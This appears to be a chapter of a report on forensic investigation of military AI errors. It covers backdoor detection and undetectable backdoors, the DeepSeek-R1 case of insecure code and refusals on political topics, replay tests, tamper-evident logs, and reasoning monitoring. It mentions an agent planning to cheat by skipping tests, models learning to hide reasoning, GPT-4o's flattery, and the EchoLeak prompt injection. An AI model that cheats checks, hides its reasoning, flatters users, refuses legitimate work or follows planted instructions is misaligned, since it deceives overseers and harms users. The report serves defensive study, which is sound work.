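In a clean model, what follows "Michael" depends on whether the prompt asked for a recipe or a history lesson, so the average probability of any one next token is usually low. The tampered model continues with the same sentence almost regardless of the prompt. Averages over a small set of prompts are imprecise, so BAIT keeps several candidate tokens at each step.

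Reese and colleagues report how well detectors performed on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. They measure performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The detector BAIT averaged 0.98, while five older search methods averaged 0.61.

BAIT depends on the attacker having planted a fixed sentence. It would miss a backdoor that made a model slightly more likely to call vehicles hostile, because there would be no such sentence to find. It might also recover a standard disclaimer that an innocent supplier had trained into the model, so a person still has to read the recovered sentence and consider who would have wanted it there.

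### The TrojAI programme

BAIT came out of TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019 and published the programme's final report in January 2026. TrojAI was meant for organisations that receive a model from someone else and cannot see how it was trained.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led the testing and produced 19,264 models, about half with backdoors. Research teams received some labelled examples, built detectors and sent them to NIST, which ran them offline on models the teams had never seen.

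In early tests, the trigger was often a coloured shape on a traffic sign. NIST made some triggers work only on one type of sign, or only in a certain position or colour. Other triggers tinted the whole picture, which is a problem for methods that search for a small patch. In a later test, a patch on one zebra made a model fail to detect that animal while still detecting the others nearby.

The table gives the best reported AUC for each approach in several rounds.

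| What the models did | Weight analysis | Trigger search |
|---|---|---|
| Found objects in images (2023) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Steered an agent through a simple game (2023) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Recognised malicious Android apps (2023) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Recognised malicious network traffic (2024) | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Generated text (2024) | Not reported | 1.00 |

Weight analysis turns each model into a list of statistics, such as the average and spread of the weights in each layer. A classifier then learns which lists come from tampered models. The method is usually fast, but a ministry that has bought one model may have few comparable models to train the classifier on. Accuracy also tends to fall as models grow, because the change can be distributed thinly across more weights.

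The perfect score for text models is limited evidence because the test set contained only 12 models and the backdoors were rather crude. For example, a model with the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" completed the whole phrase when given only "mercury", which made the tampering easy to spot.

Evaluators then ran the four detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 other models, whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. Results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. An attacker who needs a backdoor to work only occasionally might therefore choose an unreliable one. But in an earlier test on question-answering models, switching to less reliable backdoors reduced the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05, so this weakness is not universal.

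Detectors also failed to transfer between kinds of model. A detector that worked on image models often failed on text models until its designers substantially rebuilt it. Even an unfamiliar learning rate, the setting that controls how much a model changes at each training step, could disrupt a detector.

Clean models can develop weaknesses that resemble backdoors, which Reese and colleagues call "natural trojans". For example, a model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize cows, and an attacker can exploit this shortcut even though nobody planted it. Natural trojans caused many false alarms, so a working trigger does not prove that anyone tampered with the model.

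People can look at a recovered trigger, but they don't always recognise it. In a competition outside TrojAI, researchers used a method called FEUD to reconstruct image triggers, and 100 people tried to identify each one from eight options. They recognised the clownfish trigger 92% of the time but the wood grain trigger only 5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

These scores also come from NIST tests in which about half the models were tampered with. Suppose a detector catches 90% of tampered models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. With NIST's mix of models, about 95% of its alarms would be correct, but if only one model in 1,000 were tampered with, fewer than 2% would be.

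Reese and colleagues conclude that detection is feasible but remains unsolved for large language models, because these models accept too many possible inputs and their triggers can be abstract ideas. They recommend that organisations have dedicated teams attack models before deployment, check where models came from and monitor them in use.

### Scanners for language models

In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that looks for a backdoor's trigger. It prompts the model with the special markers that normally frame a conversation, which can make a backdoored model reproduce fragments of the text used to tamper with it. The scanner extracts suspicious phrases from this output and tests how each one affects the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate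 the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters and reported a low false-alarm rate, but its announcement gives no figure. The scanner works best when the planted response is fixed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner rebuilt a working trigger in most of six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, a less predictable response.

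*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests whether tampered models leak their training examples. The trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor. A model is less likely to leak a tone than a fixed phrase, but a capable attacker could choose a tone for that reason.

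In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test a simpler method, trying many candidate words and ranking them by how often they produce the unwanted behaviour. They put the real trigger among about 24,000 random candidates, so the test shows whether an examiner could recognise the trigger, not whether anyone would think of trying it. On some models, almost any candidate worked. In one, 97% of random candidates made a safety classifier label a harmful request as safe, so the real trigger's first place in the ranking meant nothing.

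Other recent detectors watch a model's answers or compare its weights with those of clean models:

- *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) checks whether the meaning of a model's answers has shifted and whether it still answers a set of control questions normally.
- *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) measures how additional training has changed the weights.
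- *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) combines several kinds of anomaly into a verdict of clean, suspicious or backdoored.

| Method | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* | 92.5% of all verdicts correct, on one backdoored model | None |
| Hughes and colleagues, word ranking | Real trigger first in 14 of 28 test settings, and in the top three in 17 | Many on models that misbehave easily |
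| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | All 50 backdoored models in one run | 2 of 6 clean models, then 0 of 6 after a correction |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | None of 3 backdoored models passed as clean | All 5 clean models rated suspicious, none backdoored |

The samples of clean models are too small to give a dependable false-alarm rate. Even a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models has a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample of six. The two false alarms that the correction removed came from clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which an honest supplier could easily use.

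Comparing a model's internal activity is more useful once investigators have the input that caused an error. TrojAI's evaluators trained simple classifiers on a model's activity with and without a known trigger. The classifiers' average AUC was 0.998 for backdoors trained to give the planted answer immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 for those trained to give it later.

A pattern of activity inside a model can identify a trigger without causing the model's response to it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers gave two language models triggers that made them switch from English to French or German. Certain patterns of internal activity identified the triggers almost perfectly but did not always control the switch. Suppressing a pattern was a better test, and for some patterns this kept the model in English. That is good evidence of a mechanism behind the switch, but not of who put it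 there.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be beyond any scanner. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, proves that under common assumptions in cryptography, an attacker can build backdoors that no efficient test can detect. "Efficient" excludes tests that would take an impossibly long time, such as trying every input. For every efficient test:

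$$\big|P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{backdoored}) - P(\text{alarm} \mid \text{clean})\big| \approx 0$$

The test flags clean models about as often as backdoored ones, so its result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and gives an investigator almost no information.

The simplest backdoor of this kind uses a digital signature. The attacker adds a check to the model that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves normally. The attacker can use a secret key to slightly change an input so that it carries a valid signature. Anyone else would have to forge one, so if the signature scheme is secure, testers who can only query the model will practically never set off the backdoor.

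An examiner with access to the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to remove that clue in models that learn from randomly generated features. The attacker can use the required training program and data, and tamper only with the numbers that are supposed to be random. The resulting model looks clean even to someone who has all the weights and training data. This stronger proof covers only particular training methods, so it does not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a large language model.

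An attacker who can only plant mislabelled examples in the training data cannot make a trigger rule this hard to reconstruct, as Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so the backdoor does not work if the rule is too hard to learn. If the model can learn it, an examiner with as many examples, each marked as a trigger or an ordinary input, can learn it too by repeating the training. In Kaneko's tests on four language models, the attacker and the examiner either both succeeded or both did no better than chance.

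Poisoned data is still dangerous, because an examiner rarely has a good set of triggers before an attack. But Kaneko's result narrows the list of suspects for an undetectable backdoor. Its maker probably controlled the training or could write to the weights, which points to a supplier, an insider or someone who broke into their systems. Planting documents on the web would not produce such a backdoor, even with the 250 documents that were enough in the experiments described earlier.

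Cryptographers have a reply to the theorem, which is that users may be able to neutralise a backdoor without finding it. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is known to be a linear function with no constant term, and M is a possibly backdoored model of it. Instead of asking for M(x), the user picks a random input r and calculates:

$$M(x + r) - M(r)$$

If M is right about both inputs, this equals f(x). If r varies widely enough, x + r and r both look random, so neither is likely to contain the trigger even if x does. Repeating the calculation with different values of r and taking the most common answer reduces the remaining risk.

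This works because the correct answers follow a known, simple rule. There is no such rule for identifying missile launchers in photographs, so practical methods retrain the model, delete parts of it or alter its inputs, with no guarantee that they will work. NIST scored removal by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success that disappeared by the share of the model's general ability that remained, so a perfect removal would score 1. The best entry on a late-2024 leaderboard for language models scored 0.52.

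Neutralising a possible backdoor may be enough for a commander, but an investigator still would not know whether there had been one. Cleaning the only copy of a model would also destroy the evidence.

### DeepSeek-R1 and insecure code

The security company CrowdStrike found something like a trigger in DeepSeek-R1, a widely available language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. In tests described in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), mentioning certain political subjects in a prompt made the model's code less secure, even though the subjects had nothing to do with the task.

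CrowdStrike combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations of the background information, such as a statement that the code was for a company in Taiwan. It ran each combination five times, which produced 30,250 answers. A second language model scored the security of the code and was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code in a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored.

When the prompt had no added subject, 19% of the code was vulnerable. When it mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the original rate, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%. With 250 answers for each variation, it means 68 vulnerable programs instead of about 48. One or two of the 121 variations might differ this much by luck, but CrowdStrike reports statistically significant effects for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs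 and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Chance is a poor explanation for this pattern because all three subjects are politically sensitive in China.

In another test, DeepSeek-R1 built a website for a Uyghur community group. The site looked finished, but anyone could open the administrator's page without logging in. CrowdStrike repeated the test several times and found severe flaws each time, whereas websites for a football fan club had much milder ones.

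DeepSeek-R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. It sometimes worked out a detailed plan and then declined to carry it out. CrowdStrike ran a downloaded copy of the model without DeepSeek's online service, so the refusals must have come from the weights rather than an outside filter.

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that someone deliberately trained the model to sabotage code for these groups. It suggests emergent misalignment instead, in which training a model to behave a certain way on one subject unexpectedly changes how it behaves on others. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Training for that purpose may have taught the model to associate certain groups with something bad, which may then have affected its code.

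VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* attributes the refusals to a kill switch designed to stop work on sensitive topics. That is plausible, since the law gives a Chinese company a reason to train its model to avoid such topics. But no rule requires insecure code, which could be an accidental side effect of the same training even if the refusals are deliberate.

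The model's behaviour cannot show whether the cause was sabotage or an accident, because both would produce worse code on the same subjects. The small size of the effect doesn't help much either. Extra flaws in one program out of 12 would be a poor way to sabotage a single target, but across thousands of users they could be useful to a saboteur and hard to notice. The kind of flaw is slightly more informative. In one example the program was not valid PHP, and a saboteur gains little from code that does not run. This is only weak evidence for an accident, because it comes from one program.

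Researchers could give an unrelated model similar political training, without any insecure code, and see whether its programming gets worse. They could also compare the results for Tibet with those for groups that the model's training would portray badly for other reasons. CrowdStrike included the Islamic State among its subjects, and if the code for it was equally insecure, a general negative association would be a more likely explanation. Researchers should remove the political words before the scoring model rates the code, in case they affect the ratings too. Proof of intent would still have to come from DeepSeek's training data or internal instructions.

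CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. This makes a measurement error less likely, but it is not an independent test. Lawfare and the OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025) both describe CrowdStrike's experiment without adding new tests. Anyone can download the weights, so another laboratory could repeat the work without DeepSeek's help.

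### Misalignment and changes by the supplier

If CrowdStrike's explanation is right, an examiner looking for a backdoor in DeepSeek-R1 would find a real link between a phrase and harmful behaviour, but would be wrong to call it an attack. The same could happen with a military model that favours easily confirmed targets because its training rewarded the wrong thing.

One clue is how widely the error occurs. A side effect of a badly chosen reward should appear wherever the reward had the same influence, while an attacker can tie the error to an arbitrary trigger, such as a yellow square. But a backdoor can also respond to inputs other than its intended trigger. Hughes and colleagues planted one that responded to phrases about Joe Biden, and it also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", in some cases 97% of the time. Retraining the model with a corrected reward would give better evidence.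 If the error disappears when nothing else has changed, the reward probably caused it.

A supplier's update can also cause errors, for example by improving a model's translations but making it worse at recognising vehicles. The error should then begin when the update arrives and affect everyone who received it. An intruder who tampered with the update would produce the same pattern, so investigators need to compare the installed model with the version the supplier meant to send.

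A supplier may also restrict what a model will do. If the model then refuses to help choose a target, the user may mistake the restriction for a fault. Investigators who have the weights can run the model without the supplier's service, as CrowdStrike did, to find out whether a filter outside the model is responsible. When a supplier offers the model only through its own servers, outsiders can't run this test or use Microsoft's scanner.

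The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude shows how a supplier's restrictions can become a security matter. A court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which puts a domestic supplier's terms of use in the same category as dangers such as foreign sabotage. An investigator has to distinguish the two, because a refusal that follows a supplier's published policy is neither foreign interference nor a technical failure.

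DeepSeek-R1 is harder to classify. If a state requires a company to train its models in a certain way, the resulting refusals are partly a deliberate act by that state. But the state may have intended the rule for the company's domestic users, without considering that a foreign ministry might later download the model.

### Identifying the attacker's tools

When an examiner finds tampering, the method may help to identify the attacker. *RED*, by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, describes the agency's Reverse Engineering of Deceptions programme, which aimed to automate this. Its software would use the traces of an attack to work out the toolchain, meaning the tools and steps that produced it. The programme covered falsified pictures, video, audio and text as well as attacks on machine-learning models.

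Route Fifty's *Reverse-engineering deception-based attacks* (2020) reports that DARPA planned to develop programs that recognise toolchains in a first phase and large databases of toolchains in a second. In DARPA's example, an intelligence analyst watches a video that attackers have secretly altered. Traces of the editing software might connect it to other altered videos.

Each attack method leaves distinctive traces. The image detectors that Carlini and Wagner defeated had the weakness of relying on these traces, but the traces can help an investigator work out which method an attacker used.

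For a backdoored model, the method also shows what access the attacker needed. If only a few layers differ from the supplier's original, someone may have edited the weights directly, which requires access to the file. If the changes are spread through the model, the attacker may have retrained it or planted data for the supplier to train on, and planting data may require only a website.

But identifying a tool does not show who used it. Researchers publish many of these methods, and Hughes and colleagues released their backdoored models and evaluation code so that others could study them. An attacker can also copy a rival's habits to shift the blame. A match with a private tool, known only from one group's earlier attacks, would be much stronger evidence, unless someone else had stolen the tool.

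## Records and replay tests

Examiners can scan a model for backdoors months after an error, but many other tests depend on things that existed only briefly. For example, examiners can show the model the drone image behind the farm lorries error again only if someone saved it. The table lists what staff need to save before anything goes wrong.

| Record | What to keep | Explanation nobody can test without it |
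|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The exact images, sensor readings and questions the model received | An adversarial input, spoofing or distribution shift |
| Retrieved documents | The text as it stood then, with its source and version | A planted or outdated record |
| Model version | A stored copy of the model and the date of each change | Tampering, or a supplier's update |
| Settings | Standing instructions, amount of randomness, random seed and hardware | A wrong setting, or chance variation |
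| Outputs | The model's full answer, with any confidence score | A change to the answer on its way to the screen |
| What the operator saw | The screen, including any warnings | A misleading display |
| What the operator did | Edits, approvals and the account used | Human error, or an intruder using a real account |

Settings are easy to overlook. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Grok's developer, xAI, blamed a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer adds to every conversation. An investigator who had kept only the model file could not have found this cause.

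Ezell and colleagues also examine EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let hidden instructions in an email extract private data. They could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the instructions for a genuine request or had recognised them as hostile and followed them anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and a log of changes to Copilot's defences.

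AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, need even fuller records. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to list what to record when someone attacks an agent. Manipulated text may be in the model's input only briefly, so they recommend saving everything the model had to work from. They also recommend recording how much freedom the agent had during the incident, which may differ from what its designers intended. The EU's AI Act, which exempts military systems, requires companies to keep logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker who works gradually may go unnoticed for longer.

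In *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz, Young and colleagues (2021) advised US national security agencies to log how AI systems operate and how people use them, but noted that no standard for AI audit trails existed yet. They also warned that an adversary who gained access to those logs might learn how the algorithm works and how to attack it.

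### The replay test

In a replay test, investigators run the recorded input through both the fielded system and a trusted copy, which is the version the military tested and accepted. The military should store this copy where nobody using the fielded system can change it. Replay tests are unrelated to the replay attacks on sensors described earlier.

To check whether the two models are the same, investigators compare their hashes. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and it works as a fingerprint because changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the code. The test then goes as follows:

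1. Copy the fielded model, its settings and its logs, and work only on the copies.
2. Compare the fielded model's hash with the accepted copy's. If they differ, check the log of authorised updates.
3. Run the recorded input many times on both models, with the same documents and settings.
4. Vary the input, for example by covering a marking on one lorry or using pictures of other lorries in the same light.
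5. Replace suspect documents or sensor readings with versions from a backup or an independent source.
6. Compare the model's logged answer with what appeared on the screen, then examine network records and the operator's actions.

| Outcome | More likely | Less likely |
|---|---|---|
| The hashes match | A cause outside the model file, or a flaw or backdoor present at acceptance | Tampering with the file after acceptance |
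| The hashes differ, and an authorised update explains it | An error introduced by the update | Tampering on the military's own network |
| The hashes differ, and no update explains it | Tampering, or a damaged or wrongly installed file | A cause unrelated to the model |
| Both models repeat the error | A bad input or document, or a flaw in the accepted model | A change made only to the fielded model |
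| Only the fielded model repeats it | A change to that model, its settings or its hardware | A bad input that would mislead any copy |
| Neither repeats it | Chance variation, an incomplete record, or a change between model and screen | A stable flaw in the model |
| Covering one marking removes the error | An adversarial input or a backdoor trigger | Poor light or unfamiliar terrain |
| Other lorries in the same light cause the same error | Distribution shift | An attack tied to one vehicle |
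| Replacing a document removes the error | A planted or outdated document | Tampering with the model |
| The screen differs from the logged answer | A display fault, or an intruder between the two | An error by the model |
| The operator overrode a correct answer | Human error, or an intruder using the account | An error by the model |

If the model's input included dozens of documents, replacing them one at a time could be slow. *TracLLM* (2025) presents a method for finding which texts in a long input led a model to a wrong answer.

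An authorised update may explain why the hashes differ and also have caused the error. An OpenAI update on 25 April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues report that each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own, and that OpenAI thought the combination might have caused the problem. Investigators should therefore also run the input on the version that preceded the update. If the fielded model's hash matches the hash of the version the supplier meant to send, tampering on the military's own network is unlikely, but someone could still have tampered with the update at the supplier.

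The accepted copy is useful only if the military reviews each new version before accepting it. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for a review after a "substantial" model update, but *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) points out that the directive does not define the term. If a supplier makes many small updates without a review, the last accepted copy may be several versions old. A difference in hashes is then very weak evidence of interference, because the supplier's own updates also change the hash.

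Rerunning a whole system is harder than rerunning a model. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) presents software that records an agent's run and can replay it using the model's stored answers. The replays made no calls to a live model in ten test scenarios, but only two of ten tasks involving outside tools ran to the end, because the software did not also supply the tools' stored answers. A replay that queries a live database has a similar problem, because someone may have corrected the bad record since the original run, which would make the error disappear.

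### Why one rerun is not enough

Language models often give different answers to the same question because they usually pick each word at random from a list of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, a model always picks the most likely word, so its answers should be identical.

In practice, a model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines reports asking a model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

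The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad\qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

A server processes several users' questions together, and the number of questions in a group affects the order in which the server adds numbers. A targeting officer could therefore get a different answer to the same question depending on how many questions other headquarters send at the same time.

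Rounding matters most when two words are almost equally likely. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a model that gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64% in another. They tested models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and group size. One model's score on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12. More precise arithmetic eliminated that variation. A trusted copy on different hardware may therefore produce different outputs from the fielded model even if their files are identical.

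Investigators need to compare how often each model makes the error. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of wrong answers from the two models, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of runs, and p the share of wrong answers in all the runs together. A standard test calculates:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

Suppose the fielded model calls the lorries an air-defence unit in 30 of 100 runs and the accepted copy does so in 10 of 100. Then z is about 3.5, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries. With 3 errors in 10 runs against 1 in 10, the shares are the same but z is only 1.1, so chance could easily explain the gap.

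Reproducing a rare error takes many more runs. If a model makes an error 1% of the time, 20 runs will miss it about 82% of the time, and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. An investigator who stops after 20 correct answers might wrongly conclude that the model could not have caused the error.

Recording the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices, makes the comparison much more sensitive. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched when the trusted copy used the same seed. About 300 tokens were enough to tell an original model from a compressed version almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999. They set the alarm threshold by measuring how much correctly configured systems differ. For one model, allowing for differences between two types of chip made a small change in sampling temperature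 harder to detect.

Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. It kept the company's service from choosing the most likely tokens, and some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. If a NATO system did this, staff might well suspect Chinese interference. A replay test could show that something had gone wrong in the service, but not whether anyone intended it.

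### Models on a supplier's servers

When a model runs only on a supplier's servers, investigators cannot calculate its hash, so they have to judge from its answers whether it is the right one. Even one-token answers can identify a model. Models asked for a random number pick some numbers more often than others, and *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses these frequencies as a fingerprint. It also cites an earlier audit in which about a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models differed from the original. Mismatches are apparently common among commercial services, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of sabotage.

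An honest supplier's system may also use different hardware or settings from the investigator's copy. *API-TAIL* (2026) warns that comparing a service with a single reference system can't distinguish these differences from a swapped model. The paper requires a test to flag any honest service no more than 10% of the time.

A supplier or intruder can evade these tests by swapping the model only some of the time. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), when 20% of answers came from a substitute, a frequency test flagged the service about as rarely as an honest one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares the answers to each test question separately and combines the results, because a service might recognise some test questions and send them to the right model. Investigators should include the question that led to the error, since a substitution limited to one district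 might not affect general test questions.

### Tamper-evident logs

All of these tests assume that nobody has altered the records, whether an intruder or an officer who wants to hide a mistake. A hash chain makes such changes visible. Each record's hash covers both the record and the previous hash:

$$h_i = H(\text{record}_i, h_{i-1})$$

H is the program that calculates the hash. In this example, the hashes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

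| Record | Entry | Original hash | Hash recalculated after someone alters record 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 The system retrieves report 212 | 7a3 | 7a3 |
| 2 | 09:01 The model labels the vehicles "air-defence unit" | c41 | 58d |
| 3 | 09:02 The analyst confirms the label | 09e | b70 |
| 4 | 09:05 The commander approves the strike | e5b | 2f6 |

Suppose someone changes "air-defence unit" to "probably lorries" in record 2 to make the commander look reckless. The record no longer matches its hash, c41. If the forger replaces that hash with 58d, record 3 no longer matches, because its hash was calculated from c41. The forger must then recalculate every later hash. The new chain is consistent, but it ends in 2f6 instead of e5b, so anyone who kept a copy of the original last hash can see that the log has changed.

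Without that outside copy, the chain offers little protection against someone who controls the whole log. Deleting the last entries is even easier than changing one. If the commander's aide removes record 4, the first three still form a valid chain, and nothing in it shows that a fourth existed. Some systems calculate the hashes with a secret key, which they replace and destroy after every entry. An intruder who arrives later cannot forge earlier entries but can still delete the latest ones.

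Like a digital signature, a hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the system wrote it. If faulty software recorded the analyst's confirmation before the analyst looked at the picture, the chain would preserve the false entry unchanged. Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges the same limit in a system that adds digital signatures and trusted timestamps. Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and no later check will detect it.

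Somebody outside the unit therefore has to keep checking the log. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's own keeper may be dishonest, for example by going back to an earlier point and adding different events. Auditors can catch this only if they have seen the earlier version and ask the keeper to prove that the new one extends it. Such proofs are very long with a plain hash chain. Crosby and Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree, which cut the proof that one event was in a large log from 800 megabytes to 3 kilobytes. An allied headquarters could hold the latest hash without being able to read the log, so this safeguard need not conflict with secrecy.

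Seyedkazemi Ardebili read the documentation of 11 common commercial products for tracing AI agents and found that, as of June 2026, none made stored records tamper-evident. Amazon's cloud service could verify its log of requests to its software, but not the text of a model's prompts and answers.

### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve this text, and suggest contracts could require it to be faithful, meaning it describes what actually led to the answer. If the text includes "report 212 places an air-defence unit here", investigators at least know which document to check first.

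The text can also expose misconduct. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning described a plan to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. But the researchers who ran the test also found that penalising a model for such thoughts could teach it to hide them. An admission in the text is therefore much better evidence of misconduct than the lack of one is of good conduct, especially if the supplier trained the model to produce acceptable reasoning. Investigators need to ask the supplier whether it did, because the text will not show this.

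Pustozerova and colleagues, citing work from 2026, add that monitoring a model's reasoning can help identify attacks on that reasoning. A planted instruction might appear in the reasoning as a sudden change of plan. Seyedkazemi Ardebili is more cautious and separates the record of a model's account of its reasoning from the record of what the model and its tools demonstrably did.

Investigators should save the model's original reasoning, because they cannot recreate it reliably. Yuan and colleagues found that tiny rounding differences early in a text can lead a model to reason differently. Asking the model afterwards why it gave an answer is even less useful than rerunning it, because the model writes a new explanation under new conditions.

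The best way to check the model's written reasoning is to test it. If the model cites report 212, investigators can run the question 100 times with the report and 100 times without it. If the wrong answer appears in 80 runs with the report and only 5 without it, the report influenced the model. If it still appears in about 80 runs without the report, something else was enough to produce the error, and the stated reason was at best incomplete.

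### Keeping evidence during operations

Staff at the front may not have the storage or bandwidth to store or send everything. For example, a drone that sends video at 5 megabits per second for ten hours produces 22.5 gigabytes, which would take 50 hours to send over a link of 1 megabit per second. A unit could instead keep the video locally and send headquarters only the images the model analysed, the text records and a hash of the full video. Headquarters could later check the video against the hash, unless the enemy had destroyed or captured the equipment first.

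Records can arrive late even on a good network. In a test with 314 machines, Seyedkazemi Ardebili's system lost no records but accepted only about 62 submissions per second, and the slowest 1% took almost 27 seconds or longer. If an attack or a missile shuts down the sending computer during that delay, the records from just before the failure may be lost.

Suppliers may hold records that the military cannot replace. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that organisations using a system may be unable to monitor everything its users put into it. As of August 2025, Anthropic normally kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, according to Ezell and colleagues. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered some customers agreements to store nothing by default. A defence ministry might want such an agreement to protect its secrets, but would then have to keep complete logs itself. Its contract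 with the supplier should guarantee access to old model versions, because logged inputs are of little use for a replay test if nobody can run the model that received them.

Commanders may also want the system working again within minutes, and the quickest repair is often to restart the computer and reinstall the software. Restarting erases working memory, which may contain the only trace of an intruder, and reinstalling can overwrite an altered model. In 1980, NORAD kept its computers running for three days to find the fault, which a headquarters in combat may be unable to do.

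The best solution is a spare system that staff can switch to, so they can disconnect the suspect computer without turning it off and leave it for investigators. The spare should not use the same database until someone has checked it, since a planted report would mislead the spare too. Without a spare, staff should stop any automatic deletion and copy the working memory first, then the model and logs. If troops are in danger and copying would take too long, it is reasonable to restore service first, but someone should write down what the repair erased so that investigators don't later mistake a missing record for evidence that nothing happened.

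## How investigations reach a finding, and who answers for the harm

Suppose engineers have shown that an old report led the system to list farm lorries as an air-defence unit. An investigator must still turn that result into a finding, meaning a conclusion about the cause with a stated degree of confidence. The finding can end careers or a supplier's contract, or lead to a public accusation against another state, so many people have a stake in it.

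### Inquiries into causes and inquiries into blame

Armed forces usually separate inquiries meant to prevent another accident from inquiries meant to establish who was responsible. After a serious crash, for example, the US Air Force often appoints two boards. The safety board can promise witnesses that their statements will be confidential, and commanders may not use those statements to punish them. The accident board receives the physical evidence but not the confidential statements, so it has to interview the witnesses again before it publishes a report.

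The promise helps because people hide mistakes that could get them dismissed. An analyst who confirmed the lorry label without looking at the picture is more likely to admit it to a safety board. Without that admission, engineers could spend months looking for a fault in the model. But the safety board's full findings usually stay inside the service, so the families of the dead may never learn what the analyst said.

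The first three rows of this table describe American practice.

| Inquiry | Purpose | Protection for witnesses | Usual standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety investigation | Prevent a repeat | Commanders cannot punish people for confidential statements | No courtroom standard; the board may name a probable cause |
| Administrative investigation | Establish facts and recommend action | Suspects can stay silent, but commanders can use what they do say | More likely than not |
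| Court martial | Decide whether someone is guilty of an offence | The rights of a criminal defendant | Beyond reasonable doubt |
| UN fact-finding mission | Identify possible violations of international law | The mission can keep names confidential | Reasonable grounds to believe |

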